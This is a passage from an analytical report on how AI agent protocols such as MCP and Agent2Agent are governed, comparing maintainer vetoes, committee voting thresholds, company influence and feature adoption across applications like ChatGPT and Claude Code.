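| Framework for extensions (SEP-2133) | Alexander | Anthropic |
| Safety when installing local servers (SEP-1024) | Delimarsky | Microsoft |
| Separating the content of requests from their methods (SEP-1319) | Working group that Van Gent led | Google |
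| Making the protocol stateless, so that each request stands alone (SEP-2575) | Working group that Van Gent led | Google |

An eighth proposal, MCP Apps, came jointly from OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight proposals are too few to estimate shares for all 46. The selection also favours Core Maintainers, because the project credits people with proposals when it promotes them.

The table still shows a division of labour, with Anthropic's staff writing or co-writing all three documents about who holds authority and Google's engineers leading work on how messages travel. There was some overlap, as the January announcement credited McCaffrey with helping to shape the governance proposals while at Microsoft. But helping with a draft carries less authority than deciding what it should propose, and only Soria Parra or Spahr-Summers could propose an amendment that winter.

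### What the July 2026 specification changed

The revision of 28 July 2026 is the best evidence of what companies other than Anthropic can achieve. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's first design assumed a lasting connection, like the one between Claude's desktop application and a program on the same computer. The application and the server began by agreeing on a protocol version and on the features each supported. The server could then issue a session ID, which the application had to include in every later message.

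This caused trouble for large services. Suppose an airline ran its MCP server on fifty machines. If a customer's agent opened a session with machine 7 and its next request went to machine 31, machine 31 would have no record of the session and would reject the request. To avoid this, the airline had to either send all of a customer's requests to the same machine or share session records across all fifty.

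In the new version, every request contains everything a server needs to understand it, including the protocol version and the application's abilities. Any of the fifty machines can therefore answer it, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* shows by comparing the old and new messages. The Model Context Protocol blog called the new version the biggest revision since the protocol's launch.

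Google's staff did much to bring it about. Van Gent recalled in Google's *Scaling AI agents with open standards* (2026) that about five people took part in the working group's early meetings, three of them from Google. In December 2025 Google invited the Core Maintainers to its San Francisco offices for two days to work through the problem. The project made Van Gent a Core Maintainer the following month, partly to keep the working group close to the people who would decide on its proposal.

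A design championed by a competitor's engineers replaced one of Anthropic's, but it is harder to show that Anthropic was overruled. Its donation announcement had already listed "statelessness" among the attractions of the November 2025 release, and both Leads signed the announcement of the final version. Anthropic also serves large numbers of people through remote MCP servers, so it had its own reasons to want the change. The revision shows that the Leads will replace their own work when someone brings a better design, but not what they would do about a change that helped everyone else and hurt Claude.

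The same revision scheduled three original features for retirement, including Sampling, which let a server use the language model of the application connected to it. For instance, a small developer could write a server that summarised documents without paying for a model, because the user's application did the summarising. The recommended replacement is to call a model company's service directly.

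The maintainers had adopted a proposal from September 2025 that extended Sampling, so they changed course in less than seven months. They may have had good technical reasons, and perhaps few applications supported the feature. But with the replacement, developers pay for model access, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell. Competition between these companies is a check on any one of them, but it gives none of them a reason to defend a free alternative to a service they all sell.

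Companies with large products also influenced how quickly the protocol can drop old features. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal on retiring features, large companies that had built MCP into their products called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt" at a maintainers' meeting in New York in spring 2026. On 1 April the Core Maintainers agreed that the project needed a formal procedure for retiring features. The resulting policy keeps a feature for at least twelve months after the decision to retire it. This is better for small developers than having no policy, since a feature could then have disappeared without warning.

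### Testing the defence

The arguments for MCP's arrangement are that seats belong to individuals, that a project this young needs someone who can make a final decision, and that staff from rival companies take part at every level.

Personal seats do limit Anthropic. If Soria Parra moved to OpenAI, he would take his veto with him, and Anthropic couldn't appoint a replacement. Something similar happened in PyTorch when Soumith Chintala left Meta. But Anthropic would keep its influence as long as the other Lead stayed, and it can decide how much of both Leads' paid time goes to MCP. The ladder asks Maintainers to put the project above the interests of any employer, but as with Apache's rule on voting as an individual, nobody can check whether they do.

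Assigning seats to individuals rather than companies also led to the present concentration. Members keep their seats when they change jobs, even if they all join the same company.

The argument that MCP is young is more persuasive, because the protocol changed quickly in its first two years and committees are slow. The governance page compares MCP's hierarchy with those of Python and PyTorch, and calls a Lead a "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a title that Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, made famous and gave up in 2018. Python's core developers now elect a council of five, and no more than two of its members may work for the same employer. PyTorch's core maintainers voted on Chintala's successor as lead. MCP has adopted the role of final decider from both projects, but not these votes.

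MCP's youth should also stop justifying the Leads' powers at some point. The rules set no date or condition for reviewing those powers, and only the Leads could propose one. The July 2025 proposal did promise to keep developing the governance "in the best interest of the project", and the vote threshold for SEPs is a sign that this is happening, though a Lead proposing to limit the Leads' powers would be a stronger one.

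Anthropic's rivals help develop MCP. Four of the six ordinary Core Maintainers work for Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and Van Gent's working group made fundamental changes to the protocol. A conference panel in Amsterdam that included Soria Parra and Cooper credited the cooperation to the neutral setting a foundation provides, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon*. But much of the cooperation began before the foundation existed. Van Gent's team at Google began meeting MCP's creators regularly after Anthropic announced the protocol, and OpenAI adopted it nine months before the donation.

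The rivals' best protection is their own products. If a Lead vetoed a change that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all wanted, the three could build it into their software as an unofficial extension, and developers would probably adopt it. A sensible Lead would expect this and look for a compromise. These companies therefore have more power over MCP than their votes give them, and that power doesn't depend on the Leads' goodwill.

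Nobody else has that kind of power. Gamba and colleagues point out that the foundation has no mechanism for challenging its decisions, and neither does MCP. The makers of the hospital software can revise a rejected proposal or write a competing one, but they cannot appeal. Disputes among the Core Maintainers go to a Lead, and Soria Parra and Novotny list no further step.

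## Agent2Agent: a committee of company seats

Nobody on the committee that runs A2A has a veto like the one MCP's Lead Maintainers hold. Google created the protocol, but it is one of eight companies with one vote each and can be outvoted. On paper, this is the most even division of power among the main agent protocols. But it covers only votes, and Google also has its own engineers, products and related protocols.

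### From Google's project to a shared one

The first commit to A2A's repository dates from 25 March 2025, according to *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026). Google announced the protocol on 9 April with more than 50 partner companies and donated it to the Linux Foundation 75 days later. According to *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025), Google was transferring the specification, the software kits and the developer tools. Seven companies formed the new project: Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow.

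Google probably gave up more formal power than Anthropic partly because it needed allies more. Anthropic kept MCP for more than a year before donating it, and by then its main rivals were using it. Google faced a competing protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol, which IBM had released in March 2025, and an agent-to-agent protocol is useless until other companies' agents support it.

IBM merged its protocol into A2A that August. IBM was not one of the seven founders, so its committee seat probably dates from the merger.

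Version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out in March 2026 and added signed Agent Cards, which let an agent check that the description it is reading comes from the company named on it. In August A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) from what Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) called the Linux Foundation's "broader portfolio". The Linux Foundation hosted A2A both before and after the move.

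The A2A Project's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) presented the move as protection from "single-vendor constraints", but the committee already provided that protection. The move had a larger effect on who decides how much money and publicity A2A gets. Five of the committee's eight companies have no seat of their own on the AAIF's board, while Anthropic, whose protocol does a related job, has one.

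### Eight votes

As of March 2026, the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* listed the eight companies and their representatives. Notes by the Lossless Group that cite the project's repository list the same companies.

| Company | Representative | Its agent product or project | Own seat on the AAIF's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Todd Segal | Agent platform in Google Cloud | Yes |
| Microsoft | Darrel Miller | Azure AI Foundry, Copilot Studio | Yes |
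| AWS | Abhimanyu Siwach | Bedrock AgentCore | Yes |
| Cisco | Luca Muscariello | AGNTCY, open-source tools for connecting agents | No |
| Salesforce | Stephen Petschulat | Agentforce | No |
| ServiceNow | Sean Hughes | AI Control Tower | No |
| SAP | Sivakumar N. | Agents in its business software | No |
| IBM | Kate Blair | BeeAI, a framework for building agents | No |

None of the eight is therefore a neutral party.

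The committee aims for consensus and votes only if it has to. At least four members must attend a meeting for the committee to make decisions, which then need a majority of those present. An electronic vote held without a meeting needs a majority of all eight members.

| Setting | Votes needed to pass | Votes enough to block |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting of four | 3 | 2 |
| Meeting of five | 3 | 3 |
| Meeting of six | 4 | 3 |
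| Meeting of seven | 4 | 4 |
| Meeting of eight | 5 | 4 |
| Electronic vote | 5 | 4 |

No company can pass or block anything alone, but three companies can pass a decision at a poorly attended meeting. Google, Microsoft and AWS, which all sell cloud services for running agents, could do this if only one or two other companies attended. The other five companies have exactly enough votes to reverse the decision in an electronic vote, but they would have to act before developers built the change into their software. MCP's maintainers closed a similar gap in November 2026 by requiring the support of more than half of the whole group.

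These thresholds do not apply to two matters, probably licence exceptions and charter amendments. Linux Foundation charters usually require two thirds of the whole committee for both, which here would be six votes.

The committee also appoints and removes maintainers, so if enough of the other companies agreed, they could take away a Google engineer's right to accept changes. By contrast, MCP's two Leads choose the people who could outvote them.

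### Whose seat it is

Each company can appoint, remove and replace its representative. If Muscariello left Cisco for Google, Cisco would send someone else and Google would still have one vote. When Den Delimarsky moved from Microsoft to Anthropic, both of MCP's Leads ended up at one company. A job change like that couldn't give one company two seats on the Agent2Agent committee, but a takeover could, because the membership rules don't cover one committee company buying another.

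Representatives on A2A's committee have little independence, because someone who votes for a change that hurts their employer can lose the seat that day. Siobhán O'Mahony's criteria for a community-managed project include authority that does not come from a person's position at work. A2A's committee fails this criterion by design, since its members vote as delegates of their companies.

The arrangement also excludes employees of companies other than the eight with seats from the committee. People from any organisation can contribute and become maintainers, and committee meetings are meant to be open to the public, but contributors do not elect any committee members. IBM is the only company in the table that was not a founder, and it had a rival protocol to give up, which few other companies have.

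Some of A2A's largest users have no vote on its committee. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant built into its devices, and the agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent is using A2A to connect its messaging app WeChat to the assistants of Huawei and other Android phone makers, so that people can ask an assistant to send a message or start a call. If the committee changed how an agent asks for permission, the change would directly affect both companies.

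### Votes compared with work

Google has an eighth of the votes, but its share of the work is unknown. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* page lists 1,289 contributors and 262 contributing organisations, and does not break down commits, specification changes or maintainers by employer. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) says the protocol began as "a Google-led initiative", which fits Google's ownership of the project for the first 90 days of its recorded history. Google has not published its share of the work since then.

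Google's share of A2A's commits would be unusually easy to measure. A2A has spent about seventeen of its twenty months under the Linux Foundation, so even a lifetime count, which usually favours the founder, would mostly cover the period of shared control. A2A's admission to the AAIF doesn't indicate Google's share, because the AAIF requires commits from only two organisations.

Google's share of the changes determines how much a vote against it can achieve. Suppose Google's staff wrote 700 of the last 1,000 changes and the committee then adopted, by five votes to three, a feature that Google opposed. Google could not block the feature, but the five companies would have to find people to build it, and Google could move its own engineers to other work, as DataStax did with Cassandra. If Google's staff had written only 200 of the 1,000, the vote would mostly decide whether the feature was built.

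A single percentage could also hide how the work divides between repositories. A2A has a specification and software kits for six programming languages, including Microsoft's .NET and Google's Go. Each company has a reason to maintain the kit its own customers use, so A2A may well share OpenStack's pattern of one dominant company per repository. The most useful thing to publish would be the employers of the specification's authors.

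Google can also extend A2A without going through the committee. The A2A Project's *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance* lets anyone publish an extension independently and requires formal approval only for extensions that the project hosts. Google and PayPal are extending A2A to purchases through the Agent Payments Protocol, which lets a shopping agent prove that its user authorised a payment. By April 2026 more than 60 organisations supported the payments protocol. Google describes it and two related protocols, for user interfaces and commerce, as part of an "A2Family".

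A company outvoted on the committee can still publish its idea as an extension, which is good. But unlike a small software firm, a company with as many customers as Google can expect others to adopt its extension. The rules for payments may also become more commercially important than the rules for exchanging messages.

### Who uses A2A

A2A had more than 50 supporting organisations at launch and over 150 a year later, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026). Google, Microsoft and AWS have built it into their cloud platforms, and the Linux Foundation reports production use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations.

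Declaring support takes little effort, so a count of working agents is more informative. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, which covers the companies in the APIs.io directory, found 421 that publish an Agent Card at the standard web address. Of these, 258 (61 per cent) follow the version 1.0 specification. Some of the rest may follow an older version, but other agents can be unable to read a card that doesn't conform.

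Interest in A2A may also have fallen. The AAIF's page shows 6,198 GitHub stars (a kind of bookmark), 70 per cent fewer than in the previous year. These must be new stars, because the total had passed 22,000 by April 2026. A fall is normal after the publicity of a launch, and stars are weak evidence of use.

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, from October 2026, provides the most discouraging evidence. It audits the ten largest technology companies, the ten most valuable AI companies, and xAI and DeepSeek. Sixteen of the 22 use MCP in their own products, and five use A2A. Four of the 22 offered no agent or agent-building platform to the general public, so five of 18 is probably the fairer figure for A2A. If partner platforms and third-party packages are included, 12 companies support A2A, although the evidence for three of them is thin. Those 12 include Anthropic, Meta, xAI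 and DeepSeek, whose models work with A2A but whose own products don't use it.

The labs have not chosen a rival standard. A2A was the only agent-to-agent protocol that more than one of the audited companies used. Agents need tools far more often than they need other companies' agents, so A2A would probably trail MCP even if every lab liked it. Because the audit selected by size and popularity, it may also miss many of the business software companies where A2A is strongest.

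Still, the labs' low use of A2A limits what even votes can achieve. If the committee required every agent to get its user's consent before passing personal details to another company's agent, the rule would apply only to agents communicating through A2A. A lab's assistant could still book a hotel through the hotel's website or an MCP server without following it.

The second route matters most for control, because a hotel can offer simple bookings through either protocol. If the most popular assistants support only MCP, the hotel will start there, and the exchange will follow rules that Anthropic's two Leads can veto. A2A's committee will decide less as MCP carries more of this traffic.

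A2A's committee matters more where businesses deal with each other. Many companies keep their customer records, orders and support requests in software from Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. A business can also run a lab's model on one of the three cloud platforms and let the agent communicate through A2A, whatever the lab uses in its own products. No cloud company, including Google, can change the rules alone, which matters in practice to a manufacturer whose agent orders parts from a supplier's agent.

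### A committee or a single decider

MCP's maintainers defend the Leads' authority partly by arguing that committees are slow. Release dates so far show little difference between the two protocols. MCP went eight months between its November 2025 and July 2026 specifications. A2A released version 1.0 in March 2026, and eight months later, in November, its stable release was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate. Dates don't measure how much each release changed, and MCP's July revision was large, but A2A's committee has still been able to produce releases.

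Another weakness of committees is that they can settle disagreements by including what everyone wants. Bucknall and colleagues trace the complexity of OSI, the rival that lost to the internet's TCP/IP, to the need to reconcile competing interests. A2A 1.0 defines eleven operations and three ways to send each one, so two agents need at least one method in common, and the Agent Card has to list which methods an agent supports. The three methods may simply reflect the needs of different customers. Unlike OSI, A2A also had working software before it had a committee.

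A more serious objection is that the companies with votes may agree with each other too easily. The A2A specification does not define a standard interface for registries, the directories in which agents find one another. The Linux Foundation lists "consolidation of efforts for registry" among the project's plans. Whoever runs the main registry could decide which suppliers an agent sees first, or charge suppliers for a listing. Several committee companies are well placed to run that registry, and the small suppliers who would depend on it have no vote.

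When one person decides, an outsider has only that person to convince, and that person can accept a good idea that several large companies would rather avoid. This arrangement works badly when the idea hurts the decider's employer. A2A's committee protects the small supplier better against Google, but it may not protect it any better against the eight companies acting together.

Other projects have nevertheless copied MCP's hierarchy. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents and is separate from IBM's similarly named protocol, describes its structure as "similar to MCP" and gives two lead maintainers the final say. The Internet Engineering Task Force wanted neither model. At a 1992 meeting, participant David Clark rejected "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of rough consensus and working code. This approach is hard to copy because it depends on a large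 group of regular participants who trust each other's judgement, and agent protocols are too new to have one.

### The December 2026 deadline

A2A's company seats were meant to be temporary. In the governance file, the present arrangement is the "startup phase", and the committee must choose a "steady state" to take effect 18 months after the project's start. The Linux Foundation (2025) announced the project on 23 June 2025, so the date falls around 23 December 2026. The committee may hold an election, give seats to subprojects' technical leads, or use another method, and it may also choose a different date.

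The committee does not seem to have announced a choice by early December. The A2A Project's *A2A protocol roadmap*, last updated in March, prioritized standard processes for contributing. In its August post about joining the AAIF, the project promised that the community would shape A2A's future but did not mention any change in who votes.

An election might not weaken Google, because contributors would presumably be the voters and Google may employ more of them than any other company. Giving seats to technical leads carries the same risk. If the leads of the specification and the six software kits each had a seat, and Google employed four of the seven, it would regain the majority it gave up in 2025. Either method would need a limit on seats per employer, such as Kubernetes's limit of one third.

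It is also unclear how many companies have to agree. If the choice is an ordinary decision, three companies could make it at a meeting of four. If it amends the charter, it probably takes six votes and the Linux Foundation's approval. Either way, the eight companies have to decide whether to give up their own guaranteed seats, and the file has no default if they can't agree or never vote.

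## AGENTS.md, Agent Skills, Open Responses and MCP Apps: standards that began in the labs' products

A2A's rules bind only the products that use A2A, whatever its committee decides about its seats. AGENTS.md, Agent Skills, Open Responses and MCP Apps depend even more on what AI companies put into their products, because each grew out of something OpenAI or Anthropic built for its own customers. The first three are projects of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), and MCP Apps is an extension of MCP.

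### What each one does

AGENTS.md is a text file in which developers write instructions for coding agents, such as how to run a project's tests. OpenAI created it for Codex, its coding agent. The first commit dates from August 2025, and OpenAI donated the format to the AAIF that December.

Agent Skills is a format for packaging a procedure so that an agent can load it when needed. A skill for expense claims might contain written instructions, a finished example and a script that checks the totals. Anthropic built skills for Claude, published the format as an open standard in December 2025 and donated it on 22 October 2026.

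Open Responses is a template for the interface that programs use to send requests to language models. Each model company has its own interface, so developers who switch suppliers often have to rewrite code. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* that OpenAI modelled the template on its own interface. OpenAI donated it on the same day that Anthropic donated Agent Skills.

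OpenAI and Anthropic released MCP Apps, an extension for interactive screens, in January 2026. Nalley traces it to OpenAI's Apps SDK, a kit for building apps that run inside ChatGPT, and to MCP-UI, a community project.

### Who can change the text

| Standard | Where the official repository sits | Written rules on who decides |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | A GitHub account in the project's name | Still to come in February 2026 |
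| Agent Skills | The AAIF links to Anthropic's account, but the specification has its own | None before the donation |
| Open Responses | A GitHub account in the project's name | None announced with the donation |
| MCP Apps | MCP's GitHub account | MCP's governance rules |

MCP Apps has the clearest rules because MCP's votes and vetoes apply to it. OpenAI, whose kit supplied part of the design, employs one of the eight voters. In February, Nalley described another voter, Paul Carleton, as a member of Anthropic's technical staff. If Carleton still works there, Anthropic employs four of the eight.

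AGENTS.md had 293 contributors from 119 organisations in July 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *AGENTS.md* page, but there is no published account of who decides on changes. Until the project has the formal governance model that Nalley promised in February, whoever has permission to accept changes in the repository decides. The format is little more than a file name and a place to put the file, so control over its text matters less than how each coding agent treats the file.

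Before the donation, Agent Skills had almost no governance. George Washington University's open-source office (GW OSPO) observed in *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* that people made proposals in a discussion thread, there was no technical charter, and Anthropic remained the steward. Google says that by November 2026 its engineers were maintaining the format with engineers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Kurtis Van Gent of Google is a core maintainer of both Agent Skills and MCP.

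It is less clear which account holds the official Agent Skills repository. In late October the Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* page still linked to a repository under Anthropic's name. That may be a mistake, because Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, had found the specification in a separate account ten months earlier, but it would still be worth correcting. If the official copy were in Anthropic's account, Anthropic could lock it regardless of who owned the trademark.

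Willison also called the specification "heavily under-specified". For example, it lets applications store extra information in a skill's metadata but only recommends choosing names that are unlikely to clash. Gaps like this leave many decisions to the companies whose products read the files.

Neither the AAIF's list of projects nor Deutscher's report names the people who can accept changes to Open Responses. Whoever they are, OpenAI would have a strong influence on the text, because the template's main attraction is that software written for OpenAI's models can move to another supplier with few changes. When OpenAI adds a feature to its own interface, the maintainers have to copy it or the template becomes less useful for switching. The template makes it easy to move to OpenAI but also to leave it, and OpenAI has more customers to lose than most suppliers. Open Responses will become a common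 standard only if OpenAI's competitors offer their models through it.

### A veto that no charter grants

An MCP feature is useful only if the applications people use support it. Each application declares which optional features it supports. Under the July 2026 specification, a server must not rely on an undeclared feature and must return an error if it needs one, according to *MCP Clients*, an unofficial guide on modelcontextprotocol.info.

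Suppose a museum sells tickets through an MCP server, and 60 per cent of its visitors use ChatGPT, 25 per cent use Claude and 15 per cent use something else. If the MCP maintainers adopt a new feature and every application except ChatGPT supports it, the feature reaches 40 per cent of the visitors. The museum still needs an ordinary version for everyone else, so the cheapest option is to build only that version. OpenAI would then have stopped the feature at this museum without casting a vote or giving a reason, which an application with 2 per cent of the visitors couldn't do.

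The table shows some of the entries in *Example Clients*, the list on MCP's website of what each application supports, as of May 2026. Resources are data that a server offers for reading, prompts are ready-made instructions that a user can pick, and elicitation lets a server ask the user a question. Sampling lets a server use the application's language model.

| Application | Tools | Resources | Prompts | Elicitation | Sampling | MCP Apps |
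|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Claude.ai (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Claude Desktop (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Copilot coding agent (GitHub) | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
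| goose (Block's former project) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tools are the only feature that works everywhere, so developers who want to reach everyone build little else. As a result, the protocol most people use is much smaller than the specification the maintainers vote on. Of the applications in the table, only goose, which the AAIF hosts, supports every feature, and it has far fewer users than ChatGPT.

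Volunteers maintain the official list, which Blues' *canimcp*, a rival table, describes as coarse and hard to keep up to date. A package called *Index of all Model Context Protocol (MCP) clients and their capabilities* showed Claude Code without elicitation in April, a month before the official list showed it with the feature. By October, Google's own documentation described support for resources in Gemini CLI. A proposal for an official compatibility table has no sponsor. Still, even the most careful of these records shows support varying widely between applications.

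Sometimes the veto amounts to a long delay. The November 2025 specification introduced tasks, which let a slow tool call continue in the background. Anthropic added them to Claude Code's terminal version about a year later, on 6 November 2026, after the maintainers had already moved tasks out of the core protocol and into an extension. Anthropic created the protocol, so rivalry does not explain the delay.

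### Sampling, which few applications supported

Sampling has been in MCP since the first specification in November 2024, but the table doesn't list it for any application from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In October 2026 modelcontextprotocol.info compared the documentation of five coding tools and found that only the documentation for Microsoft's VS Code described support for sampling. It also connected Claude Code to a test server, which recorded that the program declared elicitation and one other feature, but not sampling.

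Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* gives low adoption as a reason to retire sampling. It treats features that "see low adoption" or take too much work to implement for their value as candidates for removal, but it also notes that "many clients and servers" already had the three features it covers. Smaller applications, including goose, had built sampling. But a server developer who used it could not reach anyone on Claude or ChatGPT, so few had a reason to try. By choosing not to build sampling, the labs helped cause the low adoption that later justified removing it.

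The labs may have had good reasons to leave sampling out. A server that borrows the application's model uses up some of the user's allowance and can prompt the model with text the user didn't write. The same proposal also retired roots, which tell a server which folders it may work in, even though Claude Code and Claude Desktop both supported them.

### Skills, which a product had first

Skills began in a product and became two standards. Anthropic built them into Claude and then published the format. After a proposal to make skills a basic part of MCP, MCP developers formed a working group to define how applications find and load skills from an MCP server. The Model Context Protocol project's charter for the group says that support in existing applications "demonstrates strong demand". The result was instead an optional extension, proposed in April 2026, which the project's index now lists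 as final.

Standardising something that already works makes sense, but only a company with a widely used application can show demand this way. A small firm with an equally good idea has to persuade a working group with a prototype that few people have seen.

A company that publishes a format also doesn't have to follow all the advice that comes with it. The Agent Skills guide for application developers suggests a shared folder where any agent can look for skills, but the specification doesn't require it. According to Foma (2026), a note that an AI agent wrote after comparing the documentation without running the software, Claude Code's documentation in August listed only Claude's own folders. A team using both Claude Code and another agent could therefore have had two copies of each skill, although the format is meant to make one copy enough.

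### Claude Code and AGENTS.md

Anthropic took more than a year to support OpenAI's AGENTS.md format. When the foundation launched, OpenAI warned that without common conventions agents could diverge into "incompatible silos". Anthropic co-founded the foundation but kept using its own instruction file, CLAUDE.md.

In August 2025, the GitHub user DylanLIiii asked Anthropic in *Feature Request* to make Claude Code read AGENTS.md, noting that Codex, Cursor and others were settling on it. The request attracted more than 3,600 votes, according to Ecosyste.ms' *cc-agents-md*, a page about an add-on that provides the missing support. Foma reports that an Anthropic developer closed the request as completed on 17 August 2026 and pointed to a workaround. Anthropic changed course on 18 September, when it announced that Claude Code would read AGENTS.md in any folder without a CLAUDE.md (quoted in Sarajčić,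 2026, *I don't want AGENTS.md*).

On 22 July, Griffiths (2026) wrote in *Measuring AGENTS.md*, on the AAIF's website, that no vendor had forced the format on anyone, and prematurely listed Claude Code among the agents that had adopted it. Two days earlier, Koch (2026) had warned developers in *Claude Code doesn't read your AGENTS.md* that Claude Code "silently ignores" the file. The format did spread without a mandate, as Griffiths wrote, but this also left Anthropic free to ignore it.

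Meanwhile, users solved the problem themselves. Koch recommended creating a CLAUDE.md whose only line tells Claude Code to import AGENTS.md, or making one file a link to the other. Others installed add-ons. GitHub's Copilot coding agent supports AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and Google's GEMINI.md, according to *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions*.

These workarounds limited Anthropic's power over AGENTS.md, because a developer could bring the file into Claude Code with one line of text. An application's owner has much more control over features that need code inside the application. For example, only Anthropic can add sampling to Claude, and only OpenAI can add it to ChatGPT. A2A, which Anthropic's own products don't use, also needs such code.

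Sarajčić thinks the shared file is a bad idea whoever supports it, because an agent that writes code and an agent that reviews it need different instructions, and a common file name doesn't make different products treat the contents the same way. Claude Code's new support is partial evidence for this, since by default a project with both files gives Claude one set of instructions and other agents another. However, Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* says Claude Code can also read the two together.

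Shortly after the announcement, Szypowicz (2026) tested the new support in *Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only when telemetry is on* by putting an AGENTS.md containing a made-up code word in an empty folder and asking Claude Code for the word. With telemetry off, so that the program sent no usage data to Anthropic, Claude Code skipped the file without a warning. The feature depended on a setting on Anthropic's servers, and the program treated it as off when it couldn't check the setting.

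Anthropic was probably just releasing the feature gradually. Its November change log mentions similar remote switches for MCP tasks, part of its own protocol. Still, such a switch would let Anthropic withdraw support for a rival's format without releasing a new version. The AAIF owns AGENTS.md but does not control that switch.

### MCP Apps: one lab fewer in charge, or two labs agreeing

MCP Apps is the best evidence that Anthropic no longer shapes MCP alone. Anthropic created the protocol, and its Leads could have insisted on their own design for interactive screens, but Claude now displays screens in a format that draws on OpenAI's kit. OpenAI made a concession too, because developers can now offer the screens they build for ChatGPT in Claude, goose and VS Code.

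The same events can also be read as two companies settling a standard between themselves. Once both supported MCP Apps, any developer who wanted to reach users of ChatGPT and Claude had a reason to adopt it, whatever Google or a small start-up thought of the design.

Outside contributors had more influence here than in most of MCP's history. MCP-UI was already working when the labs began, and they built on it. But it had been a community project with no official standing, and its ideas became part of MCP because the labs decided to use them. In May, Gemini CLI didn't list support for MCP Apps, but neither did Codex or Claude Code. All three run in a text terminal, which is poorly suited to interactive screens.

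The agreement put little burden on other companies, because MCP Apps is optional. Under MCP's rules for extensions, software has to behave as if an extension doesn't exist unless the other side offers it, so an application without MCP Apps can still use everything else in the protocol.
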